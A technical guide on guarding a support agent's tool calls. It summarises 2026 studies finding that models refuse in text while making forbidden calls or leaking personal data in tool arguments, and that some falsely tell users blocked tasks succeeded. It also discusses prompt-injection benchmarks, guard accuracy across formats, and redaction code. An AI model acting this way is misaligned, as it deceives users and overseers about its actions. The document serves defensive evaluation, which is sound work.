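Foundry takes less work to set up, and Microsoft maintains it. AWS's design suits the support agent better, mainly because its hook can contain the account-ownership rule and apply it only to `lookup_customer`. It also lets the conversation continue after a false alarm. If a guard wrongly blocks a lookup, the agent can apologise and ask Dana for another way to identify the charge, whereas Foundry halts the conversation. However, an agent that continues after a block may try to get the same data another way, so every tool that can reach the data needs the rule.

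### Refusals in text, violations in tool calls

Two studies from 2026 tested how closely models' text agrees with their tool calls, and both found that the two don't always match. A team that filters only the text, to save the effort of checking tool calls, may therefore miss harmful actions.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models requests for data that the models had no authority to retrieve, such as patient records and production passwords. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing personal data as markers. Fixed rules decided which calls were forbidden, and patterns detected refusals in the model's final text. Two of the measures combine these results:

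Both GAP and LEAK mean the model attempted a forbidden call. In a GAP case, the final text refuses and contains no planted personal data. In a LEAK case, the final text contains planted personal data.

The experiment crossed six fields of work, nine scenarios, three system prompts, two wordings and three levels of enforcement, with three repetitions, and produced 17,420 usable runs. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization before calling any tool, there were 219 GAP cases in about 4,500 runs with an improper request, or roughly 5%. Every model had some, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 7% for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

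GPT-5.2 did much worse when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Under that prompt, its final text was a safe refusal in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%).

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that came after all the tool calls, so a model may have fetched a record and then refused to reveal it. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, whatever its arguments. But a real database would still have returned the record, and a later refusal would not have undone a tool call that sent an email or changed a grade.

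GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote placeholders such as "[REDACTED]" in its text where personal data would go, but included the real social security numbers and dates of birth in the arguments of its tool calls. A filter that read only the text would miss this data.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested enforcement, in which software blocked forbidden calls and redacted personal data from tool results. With the neutral system prompt, enforcement lowered the LEAK rate for all six models by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 to 13 points or more, so a small deterrent effect is possible, but there is little reason to expect one. A model learned about the enforcement only when a call failed. Some models then stopped, some tried other tools, and some told the user they had completed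 a task the software had blocked. These observations are preliminary, but they suggest checking the final text after a blocked call for false reports of success.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, asked a slightly different question: if a model refuses a request in an ordinary chat, will it also avoid unsafe calls when it has tools? They wrote each request in three versions. One was a plain chat message with no tools available, one came with tools, and one came with tools and added pressure to comply. Their main measure, *conditioned divergence*, counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

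> conditioned divergence = refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, which gives a divergence of 52%. The results for all five models were:

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence |
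|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% |

GAP compares the text and the tool calls within one run, while conditioned divergence compares two separate runs. A high divergence therefore means that testing a model's refusals in chat is a poor guide to its tool calls, not that the model refused and acted in the same run. The versions with tools were also worded differently and named specific tools, so some of the effect may come from the wording rather than the tools.

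Low divergence doesn't prove good judgement either. Command R7B had the lowest score, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, the range for all six models was only 11% to 24%, so most of Claude's advantage came from using tools less often. The comparison limited to runs with tool calls is more relevant for a support agent, whose job is to use tools.

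Instructions helped in both studies but did not solve the problem. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Gupta and colleagues also tried strengthening a signal inside the models that is associated with refusal. When they strengthened it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, the models also stopped making most of the useful ones or produced garbled text.

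Neither study covers today's strongest models. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026, and Gupta and colleagues tested older open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Neither study ran a text filter, but it is fairly safe to infer that a filter on the final text would pass the GAP cases, because that text is a refusal without personal data. The tool has also already run by the time the text exists.

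### How much a check on tool calls helps

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested whether their own guard on tool calls would catch unsafe calls that text filters can miss. They ran 400 scenarios involving payments, health data, email, files and system administration on each of four models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That gave 1,600 runs in each of four conditions.

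In the text-only condition, the guard evaluated the model's text and blocked the tool call if the text failed. In the next condition, it evaluated the proposed call and its arguments, along with the user's request and the agent's reasoning. In the last, it also gave the agent its reason for blocking a call, so the agent could revise its plan.

| Condition | Unsafe calls that ran | p-value against no guard | False-positive rate |
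|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10.6% | | |
| Text only | 8.1% | 0.060 | 2.0% |
| Tool call check | 7.7% | 0.027 | 2.2% |
| Tool call check with repair | 7.1% | 0.007 | 1.7% |

The checks on tool calls reduced unsafe calls by a statistically significant amount, while the reduction from text gating narrowly missed significance. But the difference between text gating and the tool call check was far from significant (p = 0.744), and so was the extra benefit of repair (p = 0.614). The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for using some guard than for choosing any particular one.

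Each model's unsafe rate is a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that Verma and colleagues calculated it over 250 scenarios per model, presumably the unsafe ones. If so, unsafe calls ran in 106 cases without a guard, 81 with text gating and 77 with the tool call check. The four-case difference between the last two could easily be chance. Even with repair, 71 unsafe calls got through, about two thirds as many as without a guard.

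The averages hide large differences between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, text gating worked best, cutting the unsafe rate from 8.0% to 2.4%, compared with 6.8% for the tool call check. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model usually not calling the tool when it refuses in text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, text gating only cut the rate from 9.6% to 8.8%, while the tool call check with repair cut it to 4.0%. GPT-5.3 stayed at 13% or above in every condition.

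The runs without a guard produced only one GAP case. This is compatible with Cartagena and Teixeira's results, though the two seem to conflict. Newer models and more clear-cut scenarios may explain part of the difference. Most unsafe calls in this experiment came without any refusal, so the text before the call contained evidence that a text guard could use. Together, the results suggest that a company should measure how well text gating works on its own model before dismissing it or relying on it.

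Repair looks promising because agents revised their plans 31 times after a block and never switched to another unsafe call. Task completion barely changed across the four conditions. Thirty-one revisions are too few to rule out the retries that Cartagena and Teixeira observed, but explaining the block at least gives the agent an alternative to guessing.

### Guards for reasoning

Reasoning parts may contain material that the final text leaves out. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get a banned item past airport security. The model refuses, but its reasoning describes ways to do it. If the application shows or stores the reasoning, the refusal doesn't help much.

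Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and a final response. Three other models had labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote. *F1* combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The average F1 scores were 75.75% for prompts, 66.31% for reasoning and 70.53% for final responses.

The gap between prompts and reasoning is probably somewhat exaggerated, because F1 tends to rise with the share of unsafe items, and 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 46% of the reasoning. A guard that caught 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones would score 82% on the prompts and 79% on the reasoning. This doesn't affect the gap between reasoning and final responses, where the shares of unsafe items were almost equal.

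The choice of guard matters more than the averages. WildGuard scored 86% on prompts but only 60% on reasoning, so a team that chose it for its prompt results would get a poor reasoning filter. The best guard on reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84%, but it missed 14% of unsafe reasoning and flagged 16% of safe reasoning. An application that blocked every answer whose reasoning this guard flagged would lose about one safe answer in six.

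These guards also can't reliably identify which words are unsafe. Wu and colleagues compared the passages that guards marked as evidence with those the labelling models had chosen. The best guard's overlap score on reasoning was 15%. An application can hardly redact an unsafe passage that its guard can't locate, so it would have to withhold the whole reasoning part. For the support agent, it is simpler never to show the reasoning and to keep it out of ordinary logs.

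A model's reasoning is also weak evidence that a tool call is safe. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords, a rough method, to classify the runs that contained forbidden calls. In 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 such runs, the model identified the risk in its reasoning and made the call anyway. In one, it recognised an attempt to manipulate it, resolved to follow security practices, and then requested four production secrets, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A guard that treated cautious reasoning as a sign of safety might have allowed this request, which the access control blocked.

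### Deciding which checks to add

Each extra check adds delay, false alarms and maintenance work. Even the false-positive rates of around 2% in the RAIL Guard experiment add up when an agent makes a dozen calls per conversation. The fixed rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's study also flagged legitimate runs, 3.8% of them overall and 14.2% of those by DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to make more calls than the task required. One of its flagged calls requested a full set of configuration values after the model had already retrieved the one it needed. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on how strictly a company wants to limit access.

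Guards that use a model to judge tool calls make different kinds of errors. *StepGuard* (2026) presents one that examines each proposed call in context before it runs. About a quarter of its false alarms involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. Another fifth involved clumsy but harmless work, such as inefficient planning. Of the violations it missed, 17.5% concerned authorization or privacy, and the same share involved misunderstood or malicious tool use.

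A fixed rule has the advantage for authorization. A company's database already records who owns account C-2051, so no model needs to infer it from the conversation. For most agents, the sensible first step is to write rules for the tools that can send data out, spend money or delete something, and to require a person's approval for the largest of those actions. Tools that only read private data need an ownership rule like the one for `lookup_customer`. A tool that returns public information, such as opening hours, may need only a schema check.

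Classifiers are the better choice for text that outsiders write, because fixed rules can't cover every way of phrasing an attack. In the support agent, this text includes Dana's question, her invoice and any field of the customer record that customers can edit. Once these checks are in place, a model-based guard on tool calls makes sense for tools that take free text, such as the body of an email, because a rule can confirm that the recipient is Dana but not that the message is fit to send.

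## Giving the guard structured data or flat text

Before a guard checks a message, some code converts each part into an input the guard can accept. This conversion determines whether the guard receives field names, types and nesting, and it can change the verdict. A pattern that finds a value in plain text may miss it in JSON, and some guards built for agents block many more harmless actions when the agent writes them as shell commands.

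### Three ways to present a message

A guard can receive the values in a part one at a time, all the string values joined into one text, or the whole structure serialized. For Dana Whitfield's customer record, the inputs would be:

| Presentation | What the guard receives |
|---|---|
| Each value separately | `Dana Whitfield`, `dana.whitfield@example.com` and `4155550132`, as three inputs |
| All string values joined | `Dana Whitfield` and `dana.whitfield@example.com`, on two lines of one text |
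| Whole structure serialized | `{"name":"Dana Whitfield","email":"dana.whitfield@example.com","phone":4155550132}` |

API7 documents all three for tool calls that pass through its AISIX gateway. The built-in guards for keywords and personal data check every string value, number and field name separately. Guards that moderate individual fields, such as Amazon Bedrock's and the open-source detector Presidio, also check values separately, but only strings. The remaining guards receive one text with each string value on its own line, without field names or JSON punctuation. The gateway serializes the whole structure only when it finds no text to send.

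Dana's phone number isn't a string, so only the built-in guards would read it. The other guards would get just her name and email address. If the tool also sent the record as a text block, as MCP recommends, those guards would get the phone number from that block.

The fallback can mislead a team that tests its guard with a small example. Suppose a tool takes the arguments `{"phone": 4155550132}`. The only value is a number, not a string, so a guard that normally reads joined text gets the serialized arguments, digits included. If a developer later adds `"country": "US"`, the same guard gets only `US`. A team that had tested the phone number on its own would wrongly believe the guard still reads it.

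Checking each value separately suits redaction because each match has an exact location, but a value without its label is often ambiguous. Joining the values lets a classifier read an instruction that starts in an email's subject line and continues in its body, but still omits the labels. Serializing the data keeps the labels and types but produces more text (81 characters for Dana's record instead of 50), and the guard must be able to interpret JSON.

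The system also has to serialize the data with a proper JSON library. *QuoteBench* (2026) passed six models' replies to 56 tasks through JSON tool calls. A correct serializer did no damage. When the replies were instead pasted into a JSON string without escaping, their quotation marks and backslashes became JSON syntax. GPT-5.5's replies then passed 19 tasks instead of 56, and Opus 5's passed 22 instead of 54. The experiment didn't involve guards, but a guard that received such text would be judging broken content or none.

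### Matching a field name and its value

An example in API7's *PII Detection and Redaction* shows how much a pattern depends on the presentation. An operator wants to hide a software version but keep its label, and writes this pattern:

```text
version: (\S+)
```

AISIX replaces only the text captured by the brackets in a pattern, so `version: 12.1` in a chat message becomes `version: ***`. In a tool result, the same information may arrive as `{"version": "12.1"}`. The guard checks `version` and `12.1` separately, and neither matches the whole pattern, so the version number is not redacted.

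The pattern works on prose but fails on all three presentations of the JSON, so changing the presentation wouldn't help here. The joined text would contain only `12.1`, because AISIX leaves out field names. In the serialized text, a quotation mark follows `version` where the pattern expects a colon.

API7 recommends matching the value on its own, for example by its format. This works well for email addresses and for employee IDs that always start with `EMP-`, but not for version numbers, because a pattern loose enough to match 12.1 would also match the two charges of 40.00 on Dana's invoice.

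A custom guard can instead use the field's location and mask any value whose path in the recursive walk ends in `/version`, whatever the value looks like. This is more precise, but the rule stops working without warning if the tool's developer renames the field. A schema check that rejects unknown field names would reveal the change.

Keeping values apart also prevents some misses. AISIX's card number detector is known to miss a card number written in groups if a four-digit number that resembles the start of a card comes just before it, separated by a space. An application that joins its fields with spaces could cause this by accident if one field contains a reference number and the next contains a card number. A guard that checked the fields separately would find the card number.

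### Products that combine formats

CrowdStrike's AIDR, a service that checks AI traffic, uses both structured data and flat text. According to CrowdStrike's *APIs*, detectors that redact, such as those for personal data and secrets, process the content as JSON and return it in the same structure. Detectors that only report or block, such as the one for malicious prompts, first convert the fields to text.

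This division is sensible because a redacted customer record has to remain valid JSON, or the support agent may be unable to read it. A classifier for planted instructions only has to return a verdict, so it can use whatever input format works best. A team that adopts AIDR should still test whether the conversion to text preserves field names, since some policies depend on them.

Structured data may also contain flat text. AIDR accepts messages in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, in which the arguments of a tool call are a string that contains JSON. In CrowdStrike's weather example, the tool result is also a JSON string, containing the temperature, unit and description. A guard has to parse that string a second time to reach the fields. Otherwise, it gets one long value full of escaped quotation marks.

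ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads everything as text. A dedicated pair of tags marks where the content begins and ends, and the instructions to the guard go in a separate user message. The instructions depend on the kind of content. For a conversation, AprielGuard checks the assistant's reply for harmful material and the user's message for attacks. For standalone content, it checks the whole text for both.

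ServiceNow counts documents and agent workflows as standalone content. If a company sent the support exchange to AprielGuard as a workflow, the guard would therefore evaluate Dana's question, her invoice, the customer record and the answer together. The company would have to send the invoice separately to find out whether it contains an attack.

### TraceSafe and skill with structured data

A guard that reads serialized tool calls needs some ability to interpret structured data. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether guards that are better at this are also better at detecting unsafe tool use. Its benchmark has more than 1,000 *traces*, or records of an agent's steps with its tools.

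Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, reused the benchmark and describe how the cases came about. Each unsafe trace is a harmless one with a deliberate change. There are 12 categories of change with 90 unsafe traces each, or 1,080 in total:

| Type of problem | Categories | Unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|
| A call that doesn't match the tool's interface, such as an invented tool or argument | 7 | 630 |
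| A leak of personal data, API keys or other data | 3 | 270 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 180 |

Four of the categories change only a tool's definition. The other eight change the user's request, the tool call or what the tool returned. In one example of a changed definition, an agent is about to log in to Twitter with credentials that the user has supplied. The harmless trace has a login tool whose parameters are called `username` and `password`, each with a description. In the unsafe trace, they are called `u` and `p` and have no descriptions, but everything else is identical. The agent is now sending a password to a tool whose definition doesn't show which field is for it. The traces weren't run again after the changes, so the unsafe label marks a hazard rather than an observed failure.

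Chen and colleagues used the benchmark to test 13 general-purpose LLMs instructed to act as guards and 7 specialised guard models. The general-purpose LLMs consistently did better, and a model's architecture mattered more than its size. Guards stayed accurate on long traces and became more accurate at later steps, when they had seen more of the agent's behaviour.

The guards' performance correlated strongly (0.79) with their scores on benchmarks for turning structured data into text. Their performance had almost no correlation with their resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill with structured data drives a guard's performance more than safety training does.

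That conclusion is plausible, but a correlation over so few guards is weak evidence for it. Even if the correlation covers all 20 guards, a standard 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.53 to 0.91. The interval around zero runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so a moderate link with jailbreak resistance is still possible.

Testing more guards would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show what causes the correlation. A stronger model tends to be better at many things, including reading JSON and spotting a suspicious tool call. If general-purpose LLMs scored high on both measures and specialised guards scored low on both, that alone could produce a strong correlation. The benchmark's content may also contribute, because 630 of the 1,080 unsafe traces involve a mismatch with a tool's interface. A guard can hardly detect those without reading the tool's definition closely, whereas a benchmark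 about abuse or fraud might test other skills.

Jiao and Anderson found signs of a different bottleneck. They measured how often a guard gave the unsafe trace in a pair the higher risk score. On the 180 pairs where the only change was to remove information from the definition of the tool being called, as in the Twitter example, all three open guards they tested did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. On pairs that differed in openly harmful content, the same guards were right more than 70% of the time.

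However, a simple calculation on the guards' internal activations picked out the unsafe trace up to 94% of the time. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the result was close to chance, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to an untidy definition. These guards could evidently read the structured data well enough to detect the difference but didn't use it in their verdicts, so better JSON skills alone might not have helped them.

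Reading verdicts from internal activations isn't yet a general solution. Jiao and Anderson trained several versions of a detector on six benchmarks, including TraceSafe. These versions reached a macro-F1 of 78% to 90% on TraceSafe, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe traces. When they left TraceSafe out of the training data, the versions built on Qwen3-4B scored only 42% to 48%, no better than an ordinary guard.

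### ToolRosetta's test of format

Testing whether format affects a guard requires changing the format and nothing else. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, did this for agents that act by writing code. Such agents often have one or two general tools, for example one that runs any shell command, and the real action is inside a string. Here is the support agent's lookup in the three main forms:

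```text
JSON      lookup_customer   {"account": "C-2051"}
Python    execute_python    {"code": "lookup_customer(account='C-2051')"}
Shell     execute_bash      {"command": "lookup_customer --account C-2051"}
```

The test cases came from TS-Bench, a benchmark of individual agent steps that Mou, Xue and colleagues introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). Each step has a user's request, the history so far, a proposed action, the available tools and a label of safe or unsafe. The main comparison used 1,938 steps. Of these, 1,220 came from AgentDojo, where the danger comes from instructions planted in earlier tool results, and 718 came from AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be malicious.

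The Python and shell forms had to mean exactly the same as the original, or the labels might no longer apply. A program wrote each new form and then parsed it back into a tool name and arguments. If these differed from the original, the step was left out. All 6,764 steps in TS-Bench whose arguments were valid JSON passed this *round-trip check*, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger could keep the original labels.

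Guards also change their verdicts for trivial reasons, and commercial models may give different answers to identical inputs. Two *placebos* measured this: one added a space to the end of the action, and the other left the action in JSON but added a definition of the Python tool to the list of tools. TS-Guard, for example, changed 19.4% of its verdicts on AgentDojo when the action was in shell form and 3.8% under the second placebo, so the effect attributed to the shell form is 15.6 percentage points.

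The table shows how often each guard blocked safe actions on AgentDojo. The changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | Type | False-positive rate, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | frontier LLM | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | frontier LLM | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | open LLM | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open LLM | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
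| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | open LLM | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| StepGuard | specialised | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| TS-Guard | specialised | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| ShieldAgent | specialised | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| AgentDoG | specialised | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| Safiron | specialised | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger count eleven guards because they include an extra run of Gemini without the user's request. Excluding that run, neither frontier model's error rates changed by more than 3.4 percentage points across all the forms and both sources. But four of the five specialised guards wrongly blocked 21 to 47 points more of the safe actions on AgentDojo when these were in shell form.

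TS-Guard is the clearest case because it started out accurate. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, with 196 of 868 safe steps newly blocked. It also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the unsafe steps, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe steps) still fell from 90% to 83%. On a third source, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the guard's home benchmark, its false-positive rate rose by 38 points.

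The results for AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron warrant more caution because these guards were built to judge plans or whole sequences of steps, and they did poorly on single steps even in JSON. AgentDoG blocked 63% of safe actions before the format changed. The shifts in their results show that they are sensitive to format, but are weak evidence of how accurate they would be on plans or whole sequences.

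A company that picked TS-Guard for its benchmark score and put it in front of a coding agent could find nearly a third of harmless actions blocked. A benchmark score could also underrate a guard. On AgentHarm, Nemotron's rate of wrongly blocking safe actions was 5.8 points lower in shell form, and it caught as many unsafe actions as before.

### What could explain the difference

Structured input alone doesn't explain StepGuard's stability. StepGuard reads a parsed record of the tool and its arguments, and it hardly moved. But AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron also read parsed records, and they moved more than TS-Guard, which reads text.

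One reason may be that only the outer layer of the record is structured. In shell form, it has the tool name `execute_bash` and one argument, a string containing the whole action. A guard that has learned to look for `lookup_customer` and an `account` field won't find either in its usual place.

StepGuard's training may also have helped, because it included cases with the same context but different actions. That could teach a guard to pay attention to what an action does. With only five specialised guards, though, Demirkiran and Ernstberger can't tell which property makes the difference.

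They also had an LLM rewrite each action as a sentence of ordinary prose, and TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo didn't change, so the problem isn't simply that the input isn't JSON. Something about shell commands in particular seems to cause the false positives. The experiment can't separate the effect of the syntax from that of the tool's name, because the placebo added a Python tool rather than a shell tool. A guard might have learned that calls to `execute_bash` are often dangerous. That is reasonable, since a shell can do far more than a customer-lookup tool, but it wouldn't help the guard tell a safe command from an unsafe one.

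The prose form had the smallest effect overall, but the four guards that read parsed records couldn't use it because there was no tool call to extract. So a guard's input format can exclude some content.

The text around an action also affected the guard's verdict. In TS-Bench, the agent writes a short explanation before each action. Removing it lowered Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo by 3.2 points, because the explanation there repeats the planted instruction. The same change raised AgentDoG's false-positive rate by 11.9 points and Nemotron's by 5.0. It also lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points, but only when the user's request was missing too. Gemini seems to have used the explanation to infer the action's purpose when it didn't have the request. A team should therefore test its guard with the same surrounding text that it will get in production.

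### Turning code back into a tool call

A program had generated the Python and shell forms, so another program could reverse them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that restores the original tool call before it reaches the guard. The guard then gets its usual input and returns its usual verdict, so the added false positives disappear. This follows from the experiment's design and didn't need a separate test.

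This step matters even more for fixed rules than for models. If the support agent looks up an account through `execute_bash`, the ownership rule for `lookup_customer` never runs, because the tool has a different name. A restored call would have both the name and the `account` field that the rule needs.

For Python, a strict version can be short. It reuses the `UnreadPart` error from the recursive walk:

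```python
import ast

def restore_python(code, tools):
    """Turn one plain function call back into a tool call, or refuse."""
    try:
        node = ast.parse(code, mode="eval").body
        name = node.func.id
        args = {k.arg: ast.literal_eval(k.value) for k in node.keywords}
    except (SyntaxError, AttributeError, ValueError, TypeError):
        raise UnreadPart("code")
    if name not in tools or node.args or None in args:
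        raise UnreadPart("code")
    return {"name": name, "input": args}
```

The function turns `lookup_customer(account='C-2051')` into a call that the ownership rule can check. The application should then run the restored call and discard the original code, because earlier code could have redefined `lookup_customer`.

The function accepts only a single call to a known tool with its values written out. It raises an error for loops, variables, multiple statements and other code that real agents routinely write. If an agent reads account numbers from a file and looks up each one, the numbers don't exist until the code runs, so no parser can recover them beforehand. Demirkiran and Ernstberger state that their parser isn't a defence against arbitrary code. Their experiment used one standard style for each form, and they didn't run any of the commands.

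Shell commands are harder to restore safely. Python's standard function for splitting a command treats semicolons and variables as ordinary text, but a shell acts on them. The parser should therefore refuse any command that contains such syntax. It also has to get each argument's type from the tool's definition, because a shell command doesn't distinguish the number 4155550132 from a string of the same digits.

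For code that can't be restored, the rule belongs inside the tool. If `lookup_customer` checks who is signed in, the check applies to every call, including those made from a loop. The remaining risk is code that reaches the database without the tool, which permissions have to block.

Another approach is to train the guard on several formats. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 1,000 safety cases in up to five forms: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a trace of one agent and a trace of several agents. They trained a small guard to give the same verdict on every form of a case. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, its F1 score averaged 45 points higher than the original guard's. Its performance on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed.

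The gain is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from format, because a conversation and an agent trace differ in their events and amount of context as well as in serialization. A team that buys its guard as a service also can't train it.

Pham and colleagues also measured *calibration*, how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. Every public guard they tested was off by more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. Many teams block content when a guard's score passes a threshold, such as 0.8. A threshold chosen on chat messages may be badly wrong for tool calls, so each format needs its own threshold.

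### Choosing a presentation

An LLM guard reads its policy in its instructions, and a team can write that policy as prose or JSON, whichever format it uses for the content. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compared prose and JSON policies containing identical information, for a guard that protects sensitive data in coding agents. The guard was 6.1 points more accurate with the prose policy. It had fewer false positives with the JSON policy, 1.3% against 3.0%, so its lower accuracy with JSON must come from missing more violations. Prose is the better default, although a team that cares most about not interrupting its developers might prefer JSON.

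The table below gives a starting point for each kind of guard. The row for specialised guards has the most direct support, from ToolRosetta. None of these studies tested the same classifier on both joined and serialized text, so the row for text classifiers is inferred from their training data, which is usually prose.

| Guard | Typical policy | Presentation | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
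| Pattern for a value's format | no card numbers or email addresses | each value separately, including numbers | values that match but can't be rewritten |
| Rule for a named field | hide `version` or `phone` | structured data with paths | renamed or new fields |
| Rule for a tool call | customers may look up only their own account | parsed tool call, restored from code if necessary | code that the parser can't restore |
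| Text classifier | no abuse or planted instructions | string values joined, one part at a time | numbers and field names left out |
| Specialised guard for agents | no unsafe tool use | the exact format its developers trained it on | false positives when the agent writes code |
| General-purpose LLM | rules that depend on what a field means | whole structure serialized, with the policy in prose | cost, delay and thresholds set on another format |

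## Redacting one part without breaking the message

When a guard finds Dana Whitfield's email address in the customer record, it can often remove the address and let the rest through. But the provider's interface must still accept the edited message, the tool result must stay tied to its call, and the model needs enough of the record to answer Dana's question.

A search-and-replace over the whole request can damage a message in several places at once. WSO2's *PII Masking Regex Guardrail* describes a gateway guard and gives a sample phone pattern that matches almost any run of 2 to 15 digits. In the sample, a field path limits the guard to the text of the first message. Without a path, the guard treats the entire payload as one string, and the pattern would change fragments like these:

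| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `"phone": 4155550132` | `"phone": [PHONE_0000]` |
| `"account": "C-2051"` | `"account": "C-[PHONE_0000]"` |
| `"max_tokens": 1000` | `"max_tokens": [PHONE_0000]` |

The first and third lines are no longer valid JSON, because the placeholder has no quotation marks. The second is valid, but the account number is gone.

### Editing the customer record

A safer guard edits the parsed structure, one field at a time. Suppose the policy lets the model read a customer's name but not the email address or phone number. The procedure has five steps:

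1. Locate each match by its part and field path. The email address is at `content/0/json/email` in the tool result for `call_01`.
2. Choose whether to mask the match, delete the field or block the part. A placeholder can replace the email address, which is a string. The phone number is stored as a number, so the guard deletes that field.
3. Write the change to the same path in a copy of the part, and send the copy to the model.
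4. Produce the JSON with a proper library and check it against the schema that the receiver expects.
5. Confirm that the ID hasn't changed and, in a tool call, that the tool's name hasn't either.

Before redaction, the part looks like this:

```json
{ "toolResult": {
    "toolUseId": "call_01",
    "content": [ { "json": {
        "name": "Dana Whitfield",
        "email": "dana.whitfield@example.com",
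        "phone": 4155550132 } } ] } }
```

And after:

```json
{ "toolResult": {
    "toolUseId": "call_01",
    "content": [ { "json": {
        "name": "Dana Whitfield",
        "email": "[EMAIL_1]" } } ] } }
```

This function makes the change. It takes the paths to delete and a function that supplies placeholders:

```python
import re

PRIVATE = re.compile(r"[\w.+-]+@[\w-]+(?:\.[\w-]+)+|\b\d{10}\b")

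class CannotRedact(Exception):
    pass

def redact(value, path, delete, placeholder):
    """Return a redacted copy of a JSON value, or refuse."""
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        copy = {}
        for key, child in value.items():
            here = f"{path}/{key}"
            if here in delete:
                continue
            if PRIVATE.search(key):
                raise CannotRedact(path)          # match in a field name
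            copy[key] = redact(child, here, delete, placeholder)
        return copy
    if isinstance(value, list):
        return [redact(child, f"{path}/{i}", delete, placeholder)
                for i, child in enumerate(value)]
    if isinstance(value, str):
        return PRIVATE.sub(lambda match: placeholder(match.group()), value)
    if PRIVATE.search(str(value)):
        raise CannotRedact(path)                  # match in a number
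    return value
```

If the function raises `CannotRedact`, the guard should block the part. If the tool also sent the record as a text block, that copy needs the same treatment.

When a field's meaning is known, selecting it by its path is often more reliable than using a detector. Presidio scores a match partly by the words around it. In an example from API7's *Presidio Guardrails*, a phone number scores 0.75 after the word "phone" but only 0.4 after "call", so a threshold of 0.5 would miss the second. A field value sent to Presidio on its own has no surrounding words and may score just as low. Presidio can also mislabel a match. In a sample from LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, it replaces a seven-digit "zip code" with `<US_DRIVER_LICENSE>`, which could mislead a model that receives only the placeholder.

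Writing a redaction back into the message can also cause errors. Python's `sub` keeps track of positions, but a guard that gets positions from an outside detector has to replace matches from last to first. In "I'm Dana Whitfield, dana.whitfield@example.com", replacing the 14-character name with `[NAME_1]` first would move the email address six characters to the left, and a guard that then used the address's old position would cut the text in the wrong place.

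A badly written replacement can also leave sensitive text visible. Suppose an operator of API7's AISIX gateway wants to turn `ACCT-1234-5678` into `ACCT-1234-****`. The operator captures each group of four digits and writes the replacement as `ACCT-$1-****`, expecting `$1` to stand for the first group. But AISIX inserts the replacement literally, in place of the first group only. According to API7, the result is `ACCT-ACCT-$1-****-5678`, with the last four digits still visible. Running the detector again wouldn't reveal the mistake because the pattern no longer matches, so a test has to compare the whole string with the expected one.

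If a tool call's arguments are a string of JSON, as in the format that CrowdStrike accepts, the guard also has to serialize the redacted arguments back into a string. Editing the string directly could make the arguments invalid JSON even if the outer message stayed valid.

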